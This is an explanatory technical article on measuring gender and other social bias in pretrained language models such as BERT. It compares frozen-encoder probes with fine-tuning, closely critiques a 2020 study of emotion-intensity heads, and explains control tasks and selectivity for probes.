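# Measuring bias in pretrained language models with frozen encoders and small heads, compared with fine-tuning

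## What a small head on a frozen encoder measures

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or following words from a very large body of text. Researchers test such models for social bias, meaning roughly that a model handles text about one social group differently from text about another, in a way people have reason to object to. One method keeps the pretrained weights unchanged, feeds the model's internal vectors to a much smaller predictor, and measures that predictor's accuracy or how its output differs between groups. Another trains the whole model on a task, such as guessing a person's occupation from a biography, and measures bias in the resulting classifier. The two methods can produce different results for the same model, mostly because the second changes the weights that the first holds fixed.

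### From a sentence to a vector

BERT (Devlin et al., 2018), for example, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token (CLS) in front. The encoder is the network that turns these tokens into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each token starts with one vector, and each layer of the encoder recomputes it from the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The base version has 12 layers and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Because this vector depends on the whole text, "doctor" gets a different vector in "He is a doctor" than in "She is a doctor".

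A predictor that judges whole sentences usually needs one vector per text, either the classification token's vector or the average of all token vectors (mean pooling). Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared distances between sentence vectors with labels for how related the sentences are. The mean rank correlation (out of 100) was 54.81 for averaged BERT vectors, 29.19 for classification-token vectors, and 61.32 for averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word. Devlin and colleagues had already warned in a footnote that the classification vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before further training. The low score does not make that vector worthless, because a trained predictor can pick out the useful ones among the vector's 768 numbers, which a plain distance cannot. Claims about what BERT encodes apply only to the particular vector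 and layer tested.

### Heads, gradients and freezing

The head is the small predictor. The simplest kind, a linear head, multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant: $s = w \cdot h + b$. A slightly larger head puts one hidden layer between $h$ and the output. On base BERT, a linear head with a single output has 769 adjustable numbers, compared with 110 million in the encoder.

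The training program computes the error on labelled examples, uses gradients to work out which way a small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes the change. Ordinarily the gradients flow back through the head and into the encoder. Freezing the encoder stops them at $h$, so only the head changes.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear heads in this way on image networks and named them "probes". They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the gradient so that training the probes would not change the network. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the last block. They also noted that fitting a linear head with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.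 A head with a hidden layer has no such guarantee, and its result can depend on its random initial weights.

Work on language had begun slightly earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties; others soon did the same with sentence vectors. Belinkov also explains that a probe's score depends on the original model and its data, and on the probing classifier and the data used to train and test it. A high score shows that the vectors correlate with a property, but not that the model uses that property. Later refinements such as selectivity and compression are meant to separate the head's contribution to the score from the encoder's.

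### The three designs

Bias researchers use heads in three ways.

- An attribute probe predicts the group attribute itself, for instance the gender of the person in a biography, from frozen vectors. The result is how well it does.
- A task head on a frozen encoder predicts something else, such as occupation, income or the anger in a tweet. The result is a difference between groups in its predictions or its errors.
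- Full fine-tuning trains encoder and head together on a task of the same kind. The result is again a difference between groups, but the vectors are no longer the ones pretraining produced.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) ran all three on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) turned rows of census and credit data into sentences and gave them to three open language models. They trained logistic regression, a linear head, on the frozen vectors. Separately, they tuned the models as classifiers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of fully fine-tuning the model.

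One of their tasks was to predict from the Adult dataset whether someone earns more than $50,000. With Llama-3.1, the share of positive predictions differed between men and women by 0.302 for the frozen design and 0.308 for the tuned one. On a second dataset, about employment, the gaps were 0.084 and 0.051, so the two designs can give different results. The baseline is probably the most informative result, because logistic regression on the Adult data with no language model gave a gap of 0.326. A gap of about 0.3 from a frozen encoder on this task is therefore weak evidence about the encoder, since the data can produce one that large without it.

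### Three things called bias

"He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" form a counterfactual pair, meaning two sentences that differ only in the word that marks the group. The pair helps separate three findings that are all called bias.

An encoder's vectors can carry group information. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes for gender, race, religion and age on mean-pooled vectors from six models. All 24 combinations of model and attribute reached a perfect AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) This result shows only that the word marking the group can still be read from the vector. Losing the difference between "he" and "she" would make an encoder worse without making it fairer, because it could no longer work out whom a pronoun refers to.

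An encoder's vectors can also link a group to a stereotype, for example by placing "doctor" nearer to male words than to female ones. A pair of sentences that differ only in their pronoun cannot show this, because "doctor" appears in both and there is nothing to compare it with. The attribute probe could separate the pair perfectly even if the encoder placed "doctor" exactly midway between the male and female words. Testing for the link requires at least a second occupation, such as "nurse", or sentences without pronouns.

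Finally, a system can treat groups differently. For example, a task head that estimates salary might give the first sentence a higher figure than the second. An attribute probe has no output that could show this difference. The difference also doesn't require a stereotype about doctors, since the head might score every sentence with "she" lower, whatever the job.

### Where the gap in a pair comes from

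For a linear head the treatment gap has a simple form. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the vectors of the two sentences. The constant $b$ cancels, and

$$s_1 - s_2 = (w \cdot h_1 + b) - (w \cdot h_2 + b) = w \cdot (h_1 - h_2).$$

The difference $h_1 - h_2$ comes from the encoder, and the weights $w$ come from training the head. For example, if the vectors have two numbers and the encoder separates the sentences by $(3, 0)$, a head with weights $(0, 1)$ gives a gap of 0. Weights of $(0.2, 1)$ give a gap of 0.6, and weights of $(-0.2, 1)$ give the same gap in the other direction. An attribute probe would distinguish the sentences perfectly in all three cases, because training it on the group labels moves its weights toward the direction in which the sentences differ.

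Every head on a frozen encoder receives the same $h_1 - h_2$, whatever its task or random seed. But $w$ still depends on the labels, the number of examples, the penalty on large weights and, for heads with a hidden layer, the random start. If annotators rated tweets by women as angrier, $w$ picks up a component along the gender difference. If the training set is small, $w$ may pick one up by chance. Almost no trained $w$ will be exactly perpendicular to $h_1 - h_2$, so some gap is nearly certain. A gap needs explaining if it is large, points the same way across many pairs and persists when the head is retrained.

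The effects of the encoder and the head can't be separated perfectly, because the head's training data also pass through the encoder. If an anger head is trained on tweets that never mention gender, but pretraining placed female words close to angry words, $w$ will still point partly along the gender difference, and the resulting gap can rightly be attributed to the encoder. If most of the angry tweets in the training set mention women, the same gap is much weaker evidence about the encoder. Because the number is identical in both cases, telling them apart takes a further step, such as balancing the training data or putting the same head on a different encoder.

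A head with one hidden layer follows nearly the same formula. Its gradient varies with the input, so the average gradient along the straight line from $h_2$ to $h_1$ replaces $w$.

Full fine-tuning changes both the head and the encoder's vectors. The gap becomes $w' \cdot (h_1' - h_2')$, and neither term can be separately attributed to pretraining. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022) found that the final vectors of RoBERTa-large moved a distance of 42.5 during full fine-tuning on a small reasoning task, and 20.0 during prefix-tuning, which trains only a small part of the parameters. With a frozen encoder the distance is always zero. Yang, Ding and colleagues also argue that most randomly initialised heads send chaotic gradients back into the encoder early in training. If so, the head's random starting weights also affect the fine-tuned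 vectors.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

The literature sorts bias measures into intrinsic and extrinsic. Orgad and colleagues define an intrinsic measure as a function of the vectors and the group attribute alone, and an extrinsic one as a function of a system's inputs, correct labels, outputs and group attributes. Attribute probes are therefore intrinsic, while group gaps in a fine-tuned classifier are extrinsic. A task head on a frozen encoder also gives an extrinsic measurement, but researchers often use it to draw a conclusion about the vectors.

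The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, from 2017. For a word $x$ and two lists $A$ and $B$, say male and female words, it computes

$$s(x, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(x, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(x, b),$$

and then compares this quantity between two sets of target words, such as career words and family words. Extrinsic measures compare error rates instead. A coreference system, which decides what a pronoun refers to, might fail more often when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does.

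In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether reducing WEAT scores makes applications fairer, as researchers had assumed for years. They deliberately made word vectors more or less biased and trained coreference and hate speech systems on them, across hundreds of models. WEAT scores and application bias had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most. The systems kept the word vectors frozen, so changes to the vectors during training cannot explain the lack of a consistent correlation. Either the network on top affected the application's bias, or the two measures captured different biases.

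There is decent evidence for a mismatch between measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation becomes moderate to high for coreference but stays near zero for hate speech. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) takes an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones and computes it on a different dataset, and the correlation almost vanishes ($r^2 = 0.025$).

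Studies of newer models, which people adapt with prompts rather than heads, show the same split. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model picks a given occupation when the pronoun is male. Across four models, the values before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found nearly the opposite. When eight models guessed social status from Chilean surnames, seven gave elite surnames a clearly higher probability of high status than common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. In matched hiring, admission and legal-aid decisions, five of the eight showed differences between elite and common names too small to matter, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between the models' status associations and their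 treatment of names in decisions was 0.201, though that estimate is very rough because it comes from only eight models.

An association probably affects treatment most where better evidence is missing, which would reconcile these results. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure on both sides of their comparison. Half of their sentences were ambiguous, so the model often had only a stereotype to rely on. With a plain prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 48.69% on their bias measure for ambiguous sentences and 7.30% for unambiguous ones. Abdullah X, in contrast, supplied four kinds of legitimate evidence with every decision.

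### Why freeze the encoder, and why not

The main reason to freeze the encoder is to attribute measured bias to pretraining, since fine-tuning can overwrite what pretraining put into the vectors. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, froze BERT because a task model might otherwise amplify its bias, reduce it or add some of its own. Freezing also lets researchers compare the layers of a model, or many models, under one protocol without each model changing under its own training. It takes little compute, because the encoder processes each text once and any number of heads can then train on the stored vectors. Hai and Li needed about ten minutes of GPU time for six models.

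However, many classifiers in use are fine-tuned. In 2022 Yang and colleagues called fine-tuning the most common way to get the best performance out of a pretrained model on a specific task. In their results, RoBERTa-large averaged 65.77 over nine language tasks when only the head was trained and 86.96 when the whole model was. Freezing does not always lower scores that much. Devlin and colleagues came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning on recognising names in text (96.1 against 96.4) with a frozen encoder, but their head was a two-layer recurrent network, which is not small. When freezing does lower the score by 20 points, the measured gaps between groups describe a classifier that nobody would deploy, and its errors may affect different people than the fine-tuned system's errors do.

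## Emotion scores from frozen BERT: a 2020 study of gender bias

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small heads on a frozen BERT to rate the strength of an emotion in a tweet. They then compared each head's scores for sentences about women with its scores for the same sentences about men. They froze BERT to keep a task model from distorting the result, but the head is itself a task model trained on the tweets, so freezing only partly solves the problem. They wrote that "we hold BERT accountable" for the observed bias because the heads were simple. The tables in their paper are detailed enough to check this inference, and they support it less well than the text does.

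### Five heads trained on tweets

The tweets come from a 2018 competition, *SemEval-2018 Task 1*. Its organisers (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018) searched Twitter for emotion words such as "angry", "mad" and "frustrated" and had crowdworkers compare the results. For anger, a worker saw four tweets and picked the ones whose authors seemed most and least angry. A tweet's score is the share of times workers picked it as the most angry minus the share of times they picked it as the least, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The scores are fairly reliable. When the organisers split the workers' answers into random halves, the English scores from the two halves correlated at 0.83 or more. There are separate sets for anger, fear, joy, sadness and valence (how positive the author's state of mind is).

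Bhardwaj and colleagues trained five heads, one for each training set, on the classification-token vector from layer 12, BERT's last layer, and five more on the vector from layer 11. Each head passes the vector's 768 numbers through a hidden layer of 200 units and outputs a single score, using 154,001 adjustable numbers, including constants. The training sets contain 1,701 tweets for anger, 2,252 for fear, 1,616 for joy, 1,533 for sadness and 1,181 for valence. Each head therefore has between 68 and 130 adjustable numbers per training tweet, and they mention no penalty on large weights or other restraint on them. Although each head is tiny next to BERT, it is large enough relative to its data that many different settings of its weights will fit the tweets about equally well, and those settings can respond to gender words in different ways.

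The heads predict the human scores, though not very well. At layer 12, their scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.581 (fear) and 0.666 (joy). A baseline from Mohammad and colleagues that uses only the single words in a tweet reached 0.453 to 0.585 across the five tasks, and the competition's best team reached 0.779 to 0.873. At layer 11, the fear head reached only 0.475, below the single-word baseline's 0.525.

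### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

For the bias test, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad built from eleven sentence templates in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). A typical pair is "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Seven of the templates contain an emotion word, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used only those. Each template's person slot takes 60 values: 20 female first names, 20 male first names, and ten matched pairs of phrases such as "my mother" and "my father". Its emotion slot takes 20 words, five for each of four emotions. This gives 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences.

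Names like "Latoya" have no obvious counterpart of the other gender, unlike phrases such as "my mother", so the method averages a head's scores over all the female names and over all the male names and counts the two averages as one pair. Together with the ten phrase pairs, that makes 11 pairs of scores for each combination of template and emotion word, or 7 × 20 × 11 = 1,540 in total. The valence head was evaluated on all 1,540 pairs, and each emotion head only on the 385 that use words for its own emotion.

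The 385 comparisons come from 11 contrasts between people, each repeated in 35 sentences, so they are not independent evidence. A head that scores "my dad" slightly above "my mom" in one sentence will probably do so in most of the others. A count like 366 out of 385 is good evidence that a head's preference is stable across contexts, but much weaker evidence that another head trained on the same vectors would share it.

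Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 competition entries. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the entries consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and the average differences in those entries were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the corpus as a frequent choice for testing sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

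### What the tables show

The table below shows how many pairs each head scored higher for the female version and how many for the male version. The few remaining pairs are ties. The valence counts combine four groups of 385 that the paper lists separately.

| Head | Layer 12: female higher | Layer 12: male higher | Layer 11: female higher | Layer 11: male higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18 | 366 | 31 | 352 |
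| Fear | 177 | 204 | 223 | 160 |
| Joy | 92 | 291 | 310 | 74 |
| Sadness | 339 | 44 | 281 | 99 |
| Valence | 399 | 1,130 | 1,215 | 294 |

Anger has the most lopsided result. Combining the counts with the paper's average gaps in each direction gives an overall difference for anger of about 0.030 at layer 12, with the male version scoring higher. The difference for sadness is about as large (0.032), but the female version scores higher. Fear shows almost no difference (0.004). Joy and valence scores are higher for the male version at layer 12 and for the female version at layer 11.

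The paper's text does not always match these numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the layer 12 valence head scores women higher, but in all four groups the male version scored higher in more pairs. The mistake probably arose because the paper reports one average gap for pairs where the female version scored higher and another for pairs where the male version did. The female average is larger in three of the four groups, but it covers far fewer pairs. Over all 1,540 pairs, the male version scored about 0.012 higher on average.

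The p-values are harder to interpret. The paper describes paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference within pairs could plausibly be zero, but it gives only upper bounds for the p-values. At layer 12 the bound is 0.05 for anger and 0.20 for joy, fear and sadness. At layer 11 it is 0.01 for fear and 0.20 for the other three emotions. A result with a bound of 0.20 may not meet the usual threshold of 0.05, let alone the threshold of about 0.0001 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad set to allow for their 438 tests.

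The p-value bounds also fit the counts badly. At layer 11, fear has the tightest bound although its pairs split 223 to 160, while anger has a much looser bound with a split of 31 to 352. After the team removed gender information from BERT's vectors, the layer 12 sadness head still favoured women by 243 pairs to 128, yet the paper gives a p-value of at least 0.70. A paired t-test on all 385 pairs could not produce a value that high from gaps this small and this one-sided. Bhardwaj and colleagues presumably ran a different test or grouped the pairs in a way they don't describe, so the counts and gap sizes are safer to rely on.

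### Removing one gender direction per layer

To show that the gaps came from gender information in BERT, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to take that information out. They wrote two strings of words that match except for 11 gendered pairs, such as "queen" and "king". The procedure then runs through BERT from the bottom:

1. Convert both strings into token vectors and subtract one set from the other, position by position.
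2. Use principal component analysis to find the single direction along which these differences vary most, and take it as the layer's gender direction $p$, scaled to length 1.
3. Remove that direction from every token vector $a$ by computing $a^* = a - (a \cdot p)\,p$.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the next layer and repeat.

This yields 13 directions, one for the input vectors and one for each of the 12 layers. Because the procedure works upward, each new direction captures the gender difference left after the earlier removals. The team then applied the same removals to the tweets and the test sentences and trained new heads on the altered vectors.

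The imbalances fell sharply in most cases. For anger at layer 12, the difference between the two counts fell from 347 to 52. (These are the paper's figures; subtracting its counts gives 348 and 51.) Joy fell from 198 to 20 and sadness from 294 to 114, while fear, which started with little imbalance, went from 27 to 24. The average anger gap shrank from about 0.030 to 0.003. Most pairs still got unequal scores, with only 12 ties out of 385 for anger, but the differences were smaller and no longer mostly in the same direction. The heads rated tweets about as well as before. The anger head's correlation with the human scores went from 0.627 to 0.626, and the largest drop among the ten heads was from 0.580 to 0.557, for joy at layer 11.

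The paper reports no run that removes random directions instead, and no repeats with different random seeds. The missing random-direction run is probably the less serious omission. A random direction in 768 dimensions accounts on average for 1/768 of the squared length of any given difference, so removing 13 of them would most likely have barely changed the gaps. The run would still have been a useful check that the projections don't shrink gaps merely by disturbing BERT, though the stable task correlations partly substitute for it.

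Random seeds matter more because the team trained new heads on the altered vectors, so the comparison mixes the effect of removal with the effect of retraining. Nobody knows how much the anger imbalance would have changed if they had retrained on the original vectors. But retraining alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all 16 imbalances listed across the paper's two layers fell. If the changes were due to chance, some should have risen.

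So the removed directions very likely did carry most of the gap. Whether this makes BERT the source of the bias is a different matter. Recall that a linear head's gap is $w \cdot d$, its weights times the difference $d$ between the two sentences' vectors. After removal it is $w' \cdot d^*$, where $w'$ are the new head's weights and

$$d^* = d - (d \cdot p)\,p.$$

If $d$ lies mostly along $p$, then $d^*$ is short and the gap will be small for almost any reasonable weights. Suppose $d = (3, 0.1)$, $p = (1, 0)$ and the head has weights $(0.2, 1)$. The gap is 0.7 before removal and 0.1 after it. The weight of 0.2 on the gender direction may have come from pretraining or from the tweets, and removal reduces the gap equally in both cases. Heads with a hidden layer behave much the same. The experiment therefore establishes only that the heads' scores depended on gender information in the vectors,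 which was nearly certain from the start because the two sentences in a pair differ only in gender.

### From a simple head to an accountable encoder

The sign flips are the clearest reason to doubt that the bias comes from BERT. BERT computes layer 12 from layer 11 in a single step, but the joy head favours men in 291 of 385 pairs at layer 12 and women in 310 at layer 11. Valence flips as well, and so does fear, though by small margins. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that BERT's bias depends on the layer, and they say its direction is specific to the task and the vectors, so it doesn't generalise. They may be right, but it is also possible that BERT has no stable association between gender and joy, and that each head leaned one way by chance because of its starting weights and its 1,616 tweets. One reported head per task and layer isn't enough to tell. Training twenty heads per layer would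 take little compute and would settle most of the question. If all twenty favoured men at layer 12 and women at layer 11, the flip would come from the encoder, or at least from the encoder together with these tweets.

Repeating the training would not rule out the tweets themselves, because every one of those heads would learn from the same labels. There is direct evidence that the labels carry a lean. The single-word baseline in the competition uses no pretrained vectors and no word lists, only the training tweets. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran it on their corpus, it tended to score male sentences higher for anger, fear and sadness, and female sentences higher for valence. They concluded that some gendered words turn up more often in tweets with certain emotions, and that a learning method can amplify, reverse or hide this. The 46 competition entries for anger illustrate the point: 21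 favoured women, 13 favoured men and 12 showed no significant difference, although all had the same labelled tweets to train on. (Most teams added other resources.)

The anger result is the study's most striking, but the tweets alone could have produced it, since this baseline leans the same way. The sadness result is better evidence of bias in BERT. Both sadness heads favour women, by 339 to 44 and by 281 to 99, while the baseline leans toward men. Something other than simple word counts pushed those heads toward women, most likely BERT's pretraining. The heads on layers 11 and 12 also agree, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one head's starting weights, though two heads are not many. A stronger check, which the paper does not report, would be to drop every tweet that contains a gendered word, retrain the heads, and see whether the sadness gap remains.

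Another weakness is that the heads were trained on tweets but tested on template sentences. The tweets are informal, often contain hashtags and emoji, and are scored for the writer's own emotion. "My son feels devastated" describes somebody else's. In "My wife made me feel angry", the writer is the angry person, but the wife is the cause. Learning to rate the writer of a tweet doesn't settle how a head should score these sentences. The template corpus also has no correct intensity scores, so a correlation of 0.627 on tweets does not show how well the anger head rates template sentences. Training reduces a head's error on tweets but leaves its scores on other text largely unconstrained, so some of the gap on the templates may come from how the head happens to extrapolate. Such a gap could still do harm in a deployed system, where people write unexpected sentences, but it is weak evidence about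 what BERT learned in pretraining.

BERT may still have gender bias, but the study didn't use the usual methods for separating the head's contribution from the encoder's, such as training with several random seeds, balancing the training data, or comparing the results with those from heads trained on randomly assigned labels.

### Neutral words and a classifier with two answers

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained heads with 100 hidden units, called attribute probes, to label a single word as male or female. The training set has 222 words of each kind, such as "actor" and "actress". Depending on the layer, the probes labeled between 80% and 87% of neutral words, such as "owner", "bidder" and "genius", as male. The researchers took this as a sign that BERT's vectors contain information about gender even for neutral words.

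But the classifier must give each neutral word one of two labels, and neither is right. Training places the boundary somewhere between the female words and the male words, and the training data doesn't determine where neutral words should fall. If the neutral words sit slightly on the male side, nearly all of them get the male label. A small change to the head's constant term could reduce the share labelled male from 85% to 50% without any change to BERT. The predicted probabilities would have been more informative, because they distinguish a neutral word at 51% male from one at 99%.

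A baseline classifier with random word vectors labelled 51.1% of the neutral words male, so the stronger lean towards male comes from something in BERT's vectors. A possible explanation is that many female words are marked forms of a more general word, as "actress" is of "actor", and a head that learns to recognise the marked form will label everything else male. That would include "owner" and "bidder", which look much more like "actor" than "actress". One can reasonably object to a language that treats male as the default, but this is different from an association between owning things and being a man.

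The team also trained a version with a third answer, "neutral", and 222 neutral training words, which is a fairer test. According to the table's caption, the percentages cover only the neutral words that the classifier got wrong, and 84% to 89% of these were labelled male, an even higher share than with two answers. With only two answers, every neutral word counts as wrong, so the percentage covers all of them. With three, it covers only the errors, and the paper does not report how many there were. If the classifier mislabelled 100 neutral words out of several thousand and labelled 87 of those male, the table would show 87%.

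Removing the gender directions reduced the share of neutral words labeled male in the two-answer version at layer 12 from 85.4% to 71.9%. It also left the probe worse at telling male words from female ones than the baseline with random vectors. Because the probe still labeled most neutral words male after losing that much gender information, a good part of the original figure probably reflects where the head's boundary between male and female falls.

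### Later work with fixed encoders

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) later ran the repetitions that this study lacked, though on a different task. For *The MultiBERTs*, they pretrained BERT base 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. They froze each copy and trained five two-layer heads on it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias across 60 occupations as the correlation between a head's gender preference for an occupation and the real gender balance in that job. Accuracy hardly varied between the 25 copies (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They attribute some of this variation to the training of the heads and a large part to the pretraining run.

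Differences between frozen encoders can clearly produce large differences in bias, even when the heads have the same design and training data. This strengthens the case against the encoder, but only as one particular set of weights. Another run of the same recipe on the same text could have come out much more or much less biased. The head design came from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), which had reported a bias correlation of 0.43 ± 0.08 for the public release of BERT base. The average over the 25 new copies was 0.42, so that release was typical, but nobody could have known this from a single model. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports similar instability with a different, template-based measure. Bias scores for professions were only weakly correlated between BERT models from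 different pretraining seeds, and they kept moving after the training loss had levelled off. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a single public BERT, so even a gap that survived twenty new heads would be a finding about that model, not about BERT's training method.

Research on emotion has partly moved away from trained heads. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) changes the gender in image captions, asks models such as GPT-5 mini which emotion the person feels, and counts a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion to men and women equally often. Because there is no separate head, the result can't be an artefact of one, but it also doesn't show which layer or training stage any gender difference comes from.

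Researchers still use heads on fixed vectors to test interventions, now also with larger models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) alters the gender information in vectors from BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA and feeds the results to fixed gender and profession heads. Because the heads stay the same, any change in their output must come from the vectors, which avoids the retraining problem in the 2020 study. On BERT, three methods of altering the vectors each made the gender head predict the intended gender in more than 99.8% of cases. The profession head's true positive rate gap, the difference between men and women in how often the head recognises their actual profession, still varied from 0.105 to 0.154 across the methods. The method with the largest gap also had the lowest profession accuracy, 73.95% against about 78% for the other two. Methods that control the gender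 head's predictions almost equally well can therefore leave different gaps, so the gap after one such intervention is a poor measure of how much of the original gap was due to gender information.

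## Random labels and untrained encoders: how a small head overfits

A head overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. The emotion heads of the 2020 study were easily large enough to do this, but we can't tell from size alone whether a head overfitted or how much it matters. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers who used heads to look for grammar in language models developed better checks. They trained the same head on random labels, trained it on an encoder with random weights, and measured how quickly it learned. Bias researchers have adopted all of these checks, sometimes in forms that no longer test the same thing.

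### How a head can score well by itself

A linear head on vectors of $d$ numbers can fit any two-way labelling of $d + 1$ training examples, unless the vectors all lie in the same hyperplane. For base BERT, that means 769 texts. Newer models have longer vectors. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe with 2,625 training examples and 5,376 numbers per example, enough for a linear head to fit any two-way labels on those examples. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence about what the encoder has learned, so researchers score heads on separate test examples.

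This kind of overfitting shows up on a test set. If each text gets a random label, nothing the head learns in training carries over to new texts. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this test for 13 language models and a three-way label. Accuracy averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, which is chance level, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real ones. Fitting noise mostly lowers test scores, so it is more likely to make us underestimate the information in an encoder than overestimate it.

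Two other problems can remain even with a test set. First, the same items may appear on both sides of the split. If "Latoya" occurs in fifty training texts and ten test texts, a head can learn to label vectors with traces of "Latoya" as "female", even if the encoder doesn't generally arrange names by gender. Second, the label may follow from surface words or topics that a simple word count could pick up. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its probes graded the proficiency of language learners, and their agreement with human grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) averaged 0.587 on texts like the training texts and 0.379 on new collections. Their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes this to the probes having partly learned which topics and languages went with which grades.

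### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, aimed a random-label test at memorised items. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The encoder was ELMo, a recurrent language model slightly older than BERT, and each head saw one word's vector at a time. To build the control task, they did the following:

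1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type), draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.

Each word is assigned a random tag, so if "walk" gets the adverb tag, it is labeled an adverb in every training and test sentence. Pretraining cannot have arranged the vectors around these tags, because they were assigned afterward. To score well, a head has to identify each word from its vector and memorize that word's tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus correct guesses by chance on the rest.

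Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

The table gives the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent. The restricted heads with hidden layers have 10 units per layer instead of 1,000, and the restricted linear head has an equivalent limit.

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
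|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear head raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The head uses the extra capacity almost entirely to memorize, so the score of 97.3 is no better evidence about ELMo than 97.2. Even the linear head, with about 46,000 parameters, gets 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a head, lowered the selectivity of the head with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all raised selectivity,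 at least for some settings.

Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear head tags slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because word identity is easier to read there. Similarly, a bias study that looks for the layer with the most gender information might instead find the layer where names are easiest to identify.

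Low selectivity shows only that a head could have reached its score by memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a head with one hidden layer scored 92.3 with selectivity of −0.7, while the simplest head scored 89.0 with selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives the simple head's selectivity as 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a version with dropout.) Hewitt and Liang accept that a larger head may be worth using in such a case, because the encoder may represent some of the structure in a form that the simpler head cannot extract.

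The control score depends on the encoder as well as the head. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the head with a trained prompt. Other tests in the paper had rated the prompt as unlikely to learn a task by itself, yet it got 74.48% of random tags right. Control scores are higher when the encoder keeps each word's identity easy to read, as most good encoders do. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing heads on one encoder and riskier for comparing encoders.

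### Names, occupations and whole sentences

When a probe predicts gender from biographies, first names are the natural counterpart of word types. The experimenter gives each distinct name a random label, applies it to every biography with that name, and trains the same head on these labels. If the head reaches 97% accuracy on real gender and 95% on the random labels, memorizing names could explain nearly all of its accuracy on gender.

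The follow-up is to hold out names, so that all biographies of people called Latoya are in either the training set or the test set. The head then can't rely on memorized names. It can succeed only if the encoder places unseen female names near the ones seen in training, or if the text has other clues. Pronouns are one such clue, so the experimenter has to mask them too. Random name labels always give chance results on held-out names, so they are informative only when the same names appear in both sets.

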